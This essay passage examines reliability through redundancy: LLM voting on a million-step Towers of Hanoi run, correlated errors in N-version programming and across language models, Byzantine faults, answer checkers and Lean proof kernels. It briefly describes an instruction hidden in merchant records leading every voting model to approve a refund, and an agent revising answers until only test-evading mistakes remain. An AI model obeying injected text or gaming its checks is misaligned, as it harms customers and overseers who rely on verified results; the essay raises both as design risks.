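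The 1.07% figure does not carry over to language models, because it comes from a machine in which the components that count the votes are as unreliable as the rest. When an ordinary program counts the votes of language models, the count is almost never wrong, so the result depends on whether each model is right more often than not. A system in which another language model judges the votes is closer to von Neumann's problem.

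Simply using many agents does not improve reliability either. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that von Neumann's copies all do the same work, while the agents in a typical team do different parts of a job, all of which must succeed. If a bank has ten agents each write a different section of a report, any of them can introduce an error, and no section has a second version to compare it with.

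### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied step-by-step voting to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually managed five or six disks, and with more their success rate fell to zero. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that this collapse fits a build-up of small random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning. If so, voting ought to prevent it.

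Meyerson's team used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, for each vote on each move. Each call contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. A program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, accepted it, and passed the new position to the next step.

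The program also discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. In early trials, Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that when a model's reasoning went wrong, it tended to repeat itself and then garble its answer. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Long responses were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. That number had been higher than independent errors would produce.

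The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

### Why a lead of three votes was enough

Suppose that on each step the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. This is the worst case, since scattered wrong answers are easier to beat. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The first sequence has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. Since this holds for every such pair, the chance that the right answer wins is

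$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

The chance of completing the whole task is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps, because every step must succeed.

| Lead required ($k$) | Expected wrong decisions in 1,048,575 steps, if 1% of votes are wrong | Chance of no wrong decision, if 1% of votes are wrong | Chance of no wrong decision, if 0.1% of votes are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | practically none | practically none |
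| 2 | 107 | practically none | 35% |
| 3 | 1.08 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.011 | 98.9% | 99.9999% |

With 1% of votes wrong, a lead of three would succeed only about one time in three, and a lead of four about 99% of the time. The larger lead raises the average number of votes per step only from about 3.1 to 4.1. Each additional vote of lead makes a wrong decision 99 times less likely, so a task a hundred times longer needs a lead only about one vote larger. Meyerson and colleagues chose three because it was the smallest lead that gave a predicted success rate of at least 95% at the error rate they had measured.

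The vote has to come after each small step. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would almost never get 1,000 steps right in one call, so voting only on the full result would take a very long time to produce several matching votes.

Passing on the complete position of the disks mattered as much as the voting. In the simplified model of *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a task of a million steps is feasible only if the chance of a wrong vote and the chance of losing something in the handover are both around one in a million or less at each step. If each call had instead passed on a summary that dropped something essential once in 10,000 steps, there would have been about a hundred such losses, however good the voting was. A clean summary of the current state can keep a model from repeating its old mistakes, but it must also be complete.

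Most steps needed only three votes, but step 10,241 took 18 and nearly went wrong. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it took the bottom disk for the top one and moved disk 13 onto disk 14. Some responses then wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end, so the program counted them as two different answers. If anything, splitting the wrong votes helped the right answer win. The researchers drew more samples and confirmed that the right answer's lead kept growing. They could not explain why a few steps were so much harder than the rest, which matters because a single step on which the model usually errs is enough to ruin the result of a long task.

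### What the researchers supplied

A short computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, so the moves themselves had no value. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether language models can carry out very long tasks, and the puzzle suits that purpose. The objection is still useful as a reminder of how much of the problem was already solved when the models began.

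Each prompt gave the models a strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. Models often suggest this strategy themselves, but the researchers supplied it to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. They also decided in advance what a step was and what information it required.

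Every step had exactly one right answer, in a notation that made it easy to compare votes. The notation may also have made the steps easier for the model. *LEAD* (2026) compared the Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, in which the position is a row of identical symbols. In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini made most of its errors when updating the position after a move. In the Towers of Hanoi, each disk has its own number, which makes updating much easier, and most of the model's errors came from choosing the wrong move.

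Finally, the researchers knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure error rates beforehand. They tested various models on sampled steps and found that small models without special training in reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones, and that error rates stayed stable as they added disks. When they ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, it got none of them wrong both times. They used these tests to choose a model and to decide how large a lead to require in the votes. The votes themselves did not use the right answers.

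However, this success is a single run, which by itself cannot show whether the system completes the puzzle 99% of the time or only a third of the time. Most of the evidence for the higher figure comes from the error rates and the formula. The votes provide some further support, since the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round, as the theory predicts, and accepting the first answer to collect three votes would also have produced a perfect result.

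### Voting on open-ended work

Of these advantages, the one most common in ordinary work is being given a strategy. The bank has written procedures for disputes, and those for a duplicate charge may be nearly as explicit as the rule for moving disks. But when fraud is suspected, the clerk often has to work out what to investigate.

A reliable division into steps is harder to get. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a system planned computer tasks as networks of subtasks and revised the plans as it worked. On three of the four benchmarks, most tasks needed at least one revision. On Online-M2W, one of those three, the system revised its plan in 68% of tasks, and the average plan grew from 2.1 subtasks to 4.3, largely because of retries. Not knowing the number of steps is a minor problem for voting, since requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote is enough for a task about a hundred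 times longer. A bad plan is more serious, because the agents may vote correctly on every step and still do the wrong task.

Agents could also vote on the plan itself. Meyerson and colleagues tried this on a small scale with multiplication. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated until the pieces were small enough to solve. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The models had to find the steps themselves, but in arithmetic it is clear whether a split is valid. Two sensible plans for investigating a fraud may differ completely, and a majority for one is weak evidence that it is better.

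Many of the bank's steps do have one right answer, such as finding the date or amount of a charge, or checking whether the customer has already received a refund. But three good drafts of the letter to the customer will almost never match word for word, so the voter would have to judge whether they mean the same thing, and it could get that wrong. The bank could estimate error rates by having clerks settle a sample of past disputes, but the estimates would be poor for rare kinds of dispute and only as good as the clerks' decisions.

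Later experiments have applied voting to other tasks without removing these conditions. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), one model worked through MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint, in 196 calls. A second model computed each operation three times, and the majority answer went back to the first. The two completed the procedure without a conventional program to do the arithmetic. The task is thousands of times shorter than the million-step puzzle, and the procedure again fixes every step and its answer. But voting did not correct errors by the first model, which kept track of the whole computation.

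Patel, Surendira and colleagues make much broader claims for business work in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). Their system, developed at the company Lyzr, divides a job into small actions, gives each action to several language models, groups the answers by meaning and takes the largest group. They calculate that if five models each err 5% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 0.1% of the time. They report that with up to 13 models on contested actions, the system made 3.4 errors per million actions and reliability improved 14,700-fold across financial documents, customer support and contracts.

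The improvement that Patel and colleagues report equals 5% divided by 3.4 in a million. At that rate, a single error would be expected in about 294,000 actions, and somebody would have to know the right answers to notice it. The theory behind the figures also assumes many of the conditions that held in the Towers of Hanoi. Patel and colleagues define a suitable action as one that has a unique correct output, which an observer can objectively check. They assume that each model is right more than half the time, that wrong answers seldom coincide, and that models err independently when they run with different random seeds. Interpreting a contract clause with two defensible readings fails the first condition, and if all the models learned the same mistaken reading, different seeds would do little to make their errors independent.

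## When components make the same mistake

Engineers were relying on independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams write the same program separately from one specification. Every version runs on every input, and a voter takes the majority answer. By 1986, the idea was in use in real equipment. The Airbus A310 had two separate programs controlling its flaps and slats, and Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg turned red whenever two programs disagreed. Reliability predictions for such systems assumed that teams working apart would make unrelated mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986 by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, tested this assumption directly.

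Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They gave the students the same specification, told them not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

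Six of the versions never failed, the worst was right 99% of the time, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But more than one version failed on 1,255 inputs. Given each version's failure rate, there would have been only about 127 such inputs if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults involved versions from both universities. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, written in California, failed on every one of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures across the million inputs would have been 0.3.

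Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle at one of the points may be zero but forgot that it may be 180 degrees. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

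Voting still helped. According to figures that Knight and Leveson published later, a majority vote among three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs, 15 to 20 times less often than an average single version. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have reduced failures more than 600-fold.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote him blaming a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". The critics also thought the problem was too small and 200 acceptance tests were too few. They argued that the programmers would have removed most of the faults if they had worked with proper discipline.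 They cited their own study of six versions, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because a vote goes wrong when versions fail on the same input, and in their programs faults that looked unrelated often caused this. The UCLA study had published no failure rates, so nobody could tell how often its versions failed together. Its 64-page specification also included many of the algorithms, so the teams had little room to differ. As for quality, an earlier UCLA experiment had reported an average failure rate of 27%, though perhaps on harder tests.

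Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but a replication supported them. A group led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, tested 20 versions from a separate project and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson's programs were only a few hundred lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so better methods might still reduce shared failures. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had yet shown such a reduction in a controlled experiment. More testing was not an obvious remedy either. People who design tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs, and a later study of eight versions had found that extensive testing was unlikely to expose the faults behind joint failures.

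### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even when their authors never meet. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them whose version would fail on input $x$. If two authors are a random draw from this population, both of their versions fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

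$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)),$$

where $p$ is the average failure rate of a single version. Independence would give $p^2$. The variance is an addition, and it disappears only if every input is equally hard.

The authors in this model work independently, but their versions' failures are still dependent because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. The invented cases in the table show how much this can matter. In each row, a single version fails on 1% of inputs.

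| How the difficulty is spread | Two versions both fail | Majority of 3 fails | Majority of 11 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 1% of authors | 0.01% | 0.03% | practically never |
| One input in 10 defeats 10% of authors | 0.1% | 0.28% | 0.003% |
| One input in 50 defeats 50% of authors | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| One input in 80 defeats 80% of authors | 0.8% | 1.12% | 1.24% |

Testing one version at a time cannot distinguish these cases, because each version has the same failure rate in all of them. But voting nearly eliminates failures in the top row and adds failures in the bottom row. As the number of versions grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which most authors' versions would fail.

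In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two versions can never do better than independence, since a variance cannot be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens if the teams have to work in deliberately different ways. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for another. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the failure shares for two methods, with averages $p_A$ and $p_B$, the chance that a version of each kind fails is

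$$p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)),$$

and a covariance can be negative. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, draws the conclusion that such a pair could in theory be more reliable than an independent one. If method A went wrong only on foreign-currency disputes, for instance, and method B only on domestic ones, they would never fail together.

It is hard in practice to find methods whose weaknesses differ. For two-out-of-three voting, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for dividing methods among the versions, except under conditions that nobody can verify in practice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the research in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) and concluded that diverse versions improve reliability somewhat, but that researchers disagree about how much and find it hard to say how reliable any particular system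 is. For the most demanding uses, such as flight control, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently.

### Putting a number on shared failures

Nobody can list $\theta(x)$ for every dispute that a bank's customers might raise. Engineers often use a cruder model, which divides each component's failures into those that strike all the components at once and those that occur independently. Suppose that three equally good components each fail with probability $q$, and that a fraction $\gamma$ of those failures comes from a shared cause. The shared cause then occurs with probability $\gamma q$. When it is absent, each component fails with probability

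$$r = \frac{q-\gamma q}{1-\gamma q},$$

and a two-out-of-three vote fails with probability

$$\gamma q + (1-\gamma q)(3r^2-2r^3).$$

With $q$ at 1% and no shared failures, the vote fails 0.03% of the time. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the shared cause alone contributes 0.1%. The remaining failure rate $r$ is about 0.9%, so two or more independent failures add 0.024%. The total is about 0.12%, four times the rate with no shared failures. A single component still fails eight times as often as the vote, but with no shared failures it would fail 34 times as often.

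Adding more voters would help little. Eleven components would almost eliminate failures from independent errors, but the shared 0.1% would remain. If a tenth of a component's failures are shared, voting can reduce the failure rate at most tenfold, whatever the component's error rate.

Patel and colleagues describe a business system with a reported 3.4 errors per million actions. They estimate the correlation between the errors of models from different families at about 0.08. By their formula for correlated errors, voting among models that each err 5% of the time would then give an error rate of up to 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. Because of an algebra mistake, they conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. When the formula is solved correctly, 0.99 is roughly the share of errors that would have to be independent. To guarantee 3.4 errors per million with 13 such models,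 the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005.

### How alike the errors of language models are

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again. Measurements are needed to determine whether models from different companies differ from one another more than Knight and Leveson's students did.

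Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that 349 models had given to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, averaged across all pairs. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 13%, and every pair agreed more often than chance. On a second set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, against 33% by chance.

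Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed somewhat more than others. On the larger set of models, each of these similarities raised agreement by seven or eight percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between 13% and 42%. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. They also describe a study by Goel and colleagues (2025), which found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure that adjusts for accuracy and takes account of the probability a model gives to each option.

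Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so we should expect models to agree on wrong answers more often than they would by choosing at random. This agreement still makes voting less reliable, because a tempting option is the kind of shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Faulty answer keys are a better reason for caution about the measured agreement. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer appear to share an error. As models improve, such questions make up more of their apparent errors, so part of the similarity among the best models may come from the keys. Agreement on wrong answers matters in a different way when one model judges another (see the next section).

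In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether evidence supports a claim, whether a mathematical solution is right, whether a program works, and whether a statement is true or a common misconception. They assumed that each model forms a hidden score for an item and approves it if the score passes a cutoff, and estimated how strongly two models' scores are correlated.

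Asking the same model again was almost useless. The median correlation between repeated votes was 1.00, and a majority of three hardly reduced mistakes at all. Between openly available models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. If equally good models are each right with probability $p$ and their scores have correlation $\rho$, a majority vote errs with a probability that approaches

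$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the committee grows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 14%. An endless supply of such models would therefore remove less than a third of the errors that one of them makes.

Enlarging a voting committee from three models to 25 modestly reduced Li and Hai's measure of the loss from mistakes, by about a fifth in fact-checking and by 10–13% in code review and the truthfulness questions. In mathematics, where many of the small models performed close to chance, the loss rose slightly.

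Li and Hai also tested eight models through commercial interfaces. On items that a model should reject, the average correlation was 0.90 in fact-checking and 0.78 on the truthfulness questions. These figures are weak evidence about the best current models, because the first rests on three pairs of models and the second on ten. The method also cannot estimate a correlation for a model that nearly always gives the same verdict on such items, so it leaves out models that almost never make a mistake on them.

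Unlike Kim and colleagues, Li and Hai found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike after controlling for capability and task type. The two studies measure different things, so both may be right. Neither supports the common assumption that a bank gets independent opinions simply by buying from three companies.

### Slips and misconceptions

The near-perfect correlation between repeated votes seems to conflict with the million-step puzzle of the previous section, where votes by a single small model corrected every error. The errors were probably of different kinds. In the puzzle, the model could apply the rule but occasionally slipped, and a second attempt rarely contained the same slip. Li and Hai mostly asked for only a verdict, and a model that has learned a misconception will approve it every time.

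Their results with written reasoning fit this explanation. When they asked models to work step by step before voting, the correlation between repeated votes in fact-checking fell from 1.00 to 0.80 for a group of five models. Correlations between openly available models also fell, and the drop was clear in three of the four tasks. For the commercial models, the changes were too uncertain to interpret.

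A bank can find out whether its assistant's errors vary or repeat by running it several times on past disputes with known outcomes. If the errors vary, more runs should help, but if they repeat, the bank needs a component with different knowledge or a different method. The bank can also require more than a majority before it approves anything. Li and Hai found that choosing the number of approvals according to the relative cost of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an item reduced losses by 13% compared with simple majorities. Also allowing for correlation brought the total reduction to 16%. But unanimous approval by models that tend to make the same mistakes is not much stronger evidence than approval by one of them.

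### Three models reading chemical hazard pages

Tunctürk and colleagues used voting in a system that extracts official hazard warnings. Three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each read images of a web page from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the hazard codes on it. A program then kept every code that a majority reported. The test used nine substances, with ten runs on each.

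None of the models failed on the two substances that had a single code. On the other seven, the results were as follows.

| Component or system | Failures | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 | 70 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 70 |

The vote was far better than the weakest model and better than the middle one, but a designer could have done at least as well with GPT-5-mini alone. Tunctürk and colleagues have too little evidence to say whether the vote or the best model is more reliable. They recommend comparing a voting system with its best member rather than its average one, which is sound advice provided the designer knows beforehand which member is best.

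The vote failed once, when a server error lost Gemini's answer and Qwen left out a code. The two remaining models had to agree, so the vote failed without two models making the same mistake. The program's rule for missing answers was therefore as important as the models. The researchers calculated that if the voter itself failed on 5% of demands, the estimated failure rate of the whole system would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%. The range for the middle model alone was 8.2% to 12.6%, so the system would lose most of its advantage over that model.

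Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although independence would have predicted about three joint failures. This is almost no evidence against correlated errors, because all of Gemini's failures concerned one substance and Qwen's concerned three. If those substances had been picked at random from the seven, the chance of no overlap would have been four in seven. Running a test ten times shows how much a model varies on that substance but adds little knowledge about others.

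Their model of shared causes also has a gap, because it counts a failure as shared only if all three models fail. The rate of shared failures therefore can't exceed the strongest model's failure rate. GPT-5-mini, the strongest, hardly ever failed, so varying the shared fraction from 0 to 100% made little difference to the result. But the two weaker models could still make the same mistake on a page that GPT-5-mini reads correctly, and outvote it.

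The experiment also left out one shared cause of error. In the full system, another agent first finds the page, and if it finds the wrong one, all three models will accurately report the hazards of the wrong chemical. Similarly, three assistants that receive the wrong customer's account summary may agree on a refund that isn't owed.

### Components that may do anything

In all these cases, a faulty component gives one wrong answer, which everyone sees. But designers of distributed computer systems sometimes have to assume that a faulty machine may send different answers to different machines, whether by accident or because an attacker controls it. They call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The central result, as Patel and colleagues summarise it, is that a system needs at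 least $3f+1$ components to withstand $f$ that may behave arbitrarily.

Three components are too few to guarantee agreement if one of them may send false or conflicting messages. Suppose programs A, B and C must all record the same decision about a refund, which A announces. B receives "yes" from A, but C reports that A sent it "no". B can't tell whether C is misreporting or A sent them different answers, because it receives the same messages in both cases. If C is at fault, B should follow A. But if B and C both follow that rule and A is at fault, B records "yes" and C records "no". With a fourth program, the three listeners can compare what A sent each of them and take the majority. They then reach the same decision if A is at fault, and if a listener is at fault, the other two still record A's decision.

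This result assumes that messages between working components arrive unaltered, and that each receiver knows who sent a message and can notice when one is missing. It also assumes that the components cannot sign their messages with unforgeable signatures. If they can, fewer components can be enough.

Patel and colleagues argue that their system needs only $2f+1$ models, because a model's errors are not malicious and so can be treated as crashes. The number is defensible, but the reason is not, since a crashed component gives no answer and a mistaken model gives a wrong one. A total of $2f+1$ is enough because a single dependable program collects all the answers. If the $f+1$ sound models all give the same correct answer, they outvote the other $f$, even if those are malicious. The system then depends on the program that counts the votes. A bank that runs several copies of that program for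 safety has to make the copies agree, and the larger requirement applies again.

The calculations for voting assume that errors are independent, but the Byzantine result allows any $f$ components to fail together, for any reason. Somebody must still justify the value of $f$, which is the hard part when the components are language models. For example, every model reads the merchant's records, where a fraudster could hide an instruction to approve the refund. If one model follows it, the others may well do so too, and then no number of additional models would make the vote safe. A plain program that compares the refund with the original charge would not be affected, because it never reads the merchant's text.

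## Checking an answer instead of trusting its source

A checker is a component that accepts or rejects another component's answer. For example, a program can compare a refund with the original charge and reject it if it is too large. This program could not settle a dispute itself, but it doesn't need to understand the customer's complaint or know how the assistant arrived at the figure. Checkers are useful because recognising a right answer is often much easier than finding one.

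Factorisation is the standard example. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He had reportedly spent three years of Sundays looking for the two factors, but anyone can check them with one long multiplication. A proof may also take years to find, while a reader only has to check that each line follows from earlier ones. Some answers can't be checked this way. If Cole had merely claimed that the number was prime, readers would have had no factors to multiply.

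Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, found a way to check some answers of this kind by running the program on further inputs. Suppose a program compares two networks of points and lines and reports that they are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and has the program test whether the result matches the first network. If the networks really are different, a correct program's answer will always match the checker's choice. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about which one was picked, so the program's answer will match the choice only half the time. The chance that a wrong report of "different" passes 20 such rounds is less than one in a million.

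This guarantee covers a single answer, so the program may still fail on other inputs. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker's own work to take less time than solving the problem, so that it could not repeat the calculation and its mistakes. A research proposal in the grant database Grantome presents program checking as a compromise between proving a whole program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee. The method needs a precise definition of a right answer, and nobody has one for a polite and fair letter to a customer.

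### How many wrong answers get through

Most checkers make mistakes of their own. Let $w$ be the share of the producer's answers that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the checker catches, and $a$ the share of right answers that it passes. The accepted answers then consist of $w(1-c)$ wrong ones and $(1-w)a$ right ones, so the error rate among them is

$$\frac{w(1-c)}{w(1-c)+(1-w)a}.$$

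Suppose a checker catches 95% of wrong answers and passes 90% of right ones, and it receives 10,000 answers from each of two producers.

| | Producer wrong 20% of the time | Producer wrong 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 8,000 | 100 |
| Right answers accepted | 7,200 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 2,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 495 |
| **Wrong among accepted** | **1.4%** | **85%** |

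The checker is equally good in both columns. It divides the odds that an answer is wrong by 18 (90% divided by 5%). For the first producer, those odds fall from 1:4 to 1:72, but for the second they start at 99:1, so answers that pass the check are still more than five times as likely to be wrong as right.

Programmers often tell an AI agent to keep trying until the tests pass. On a task that the agent gets wrong 99% of the time, it will need about 17 attempts on average, and the answer that finally passes will be wrong 85% of the time. Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that some answer will pass, but not that the passing answer is correct.

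The damage is easy to miss when easy and hard tasks arrive together. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are like the first column and half like the second. If it tries each task once and reports failure when the tests fail, 7.5% of the answers it delivers are wrong. If it retries every task until something passes, 43% are wrong. Recording the number of attempts helps identify the hard tasks, because an answer that passes at the first attempt belongs to an easy task 93% of the time, while one that passes at the tenth almost certainly belongs to a hard one. A bank could limit the number of attempts, or send late successes to a clerk. Reducing the error rate on the hard tasks to 1% by checking alone would require a checker that misses only about one wrong answer in 11,000.

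These figures assume that the checker misses wrong answers at random. But a fixed set of tests misses the same kinds of mistake every time, and an agent that can see which tests failed may keep changing its answer until only mistakes the tests can't detect remain. Tests that catch 95% of ordinary wrong answers may then catch a much smaller share of that agent's wrong answers.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

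A much stronger guarantee is possible if the checker is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. In the early 1990s, Littlewood helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it faultless, and it had to meet a target of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

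Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two such channels, because both are more likely to fail on hard demands. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, proposed a different calculation. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail critically. If assessors know both values, then

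$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

The multiplication is valid because channel B either contains a fault or doesn't, whichever demand comes next. A's failure may show that this demand is hard, but it isn't evidence about whether B contains a fault. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so they don't need to know how often the two would fail together. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

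Because B is a single device, Littlewood and Rushby interpret the chance that it is imperfect as the share of imperfect products among all those that the same kind of development and scrutiny might have produced. Assessors have to judge this share from proofs, analysis and tests. Finding a single fault disproves the claim that B is perfect, and the engineers then have to replace the channel.

Assessors don't know $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ for causes that would defeat both channels, which gives a bound of about

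$$C + P_A \times P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' own probabilities. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for $C$, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors apply to claims about common causes. With the figures above, the bound becomes 2 in 100,000, and improving either channel could at most halve it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

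The bank's comparison program is a good candidate for channel B. If the assistant tries to refund more than the charge in one dispute in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the program has a fault, excessive refunds should get through in at most one dispute in 100,000. That figure excludes failures with a common cause, such as both components reading the wrong customer's record. The result covers only the property that the program checks, so a refund that the bank doesn't owe will pass if it is no larger than the charge.

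### Small kernels and untrusted proofs

Mathematicians have built checkers of this kind for proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how Thomas Hales combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations to prove a conjecture about packing spheres. After years of work, the journal's referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

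Lean, now the best-known tool for checking proofs, is a programming language in which an author writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from fixed logical rules. Readers don't need to trust the proof's source, because the kernel should reject every wrong step, even if a language model tries a thousand of them.

The 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 show the difference that such checks make. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. A day after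 the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. None of the three had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the collection to be right or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs.

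The accepted-error formula supports his concern. Suppose that a model proves one problem in ten correctly and writes a convincing but wrong proof for each of the others. If a reviewer catches 95% of the wrong proofs and passes 90% of the right ones, a third of the accepted proofs will be wrong. If a kernel checks them instead and lets through one wrong proof in a million, almost none will be. OpenAI's model may have returned no proof for hard problems instead of a wrong one, in which case the unformalised papers are safer than this example suggests. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because OpenAI has not published the failures, though Sutherland has asked it to.

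### What a kernel does not check

A Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one people have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, under which $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The Lean statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and setting $a$, $b$ and $c$ to zero solves the equation.

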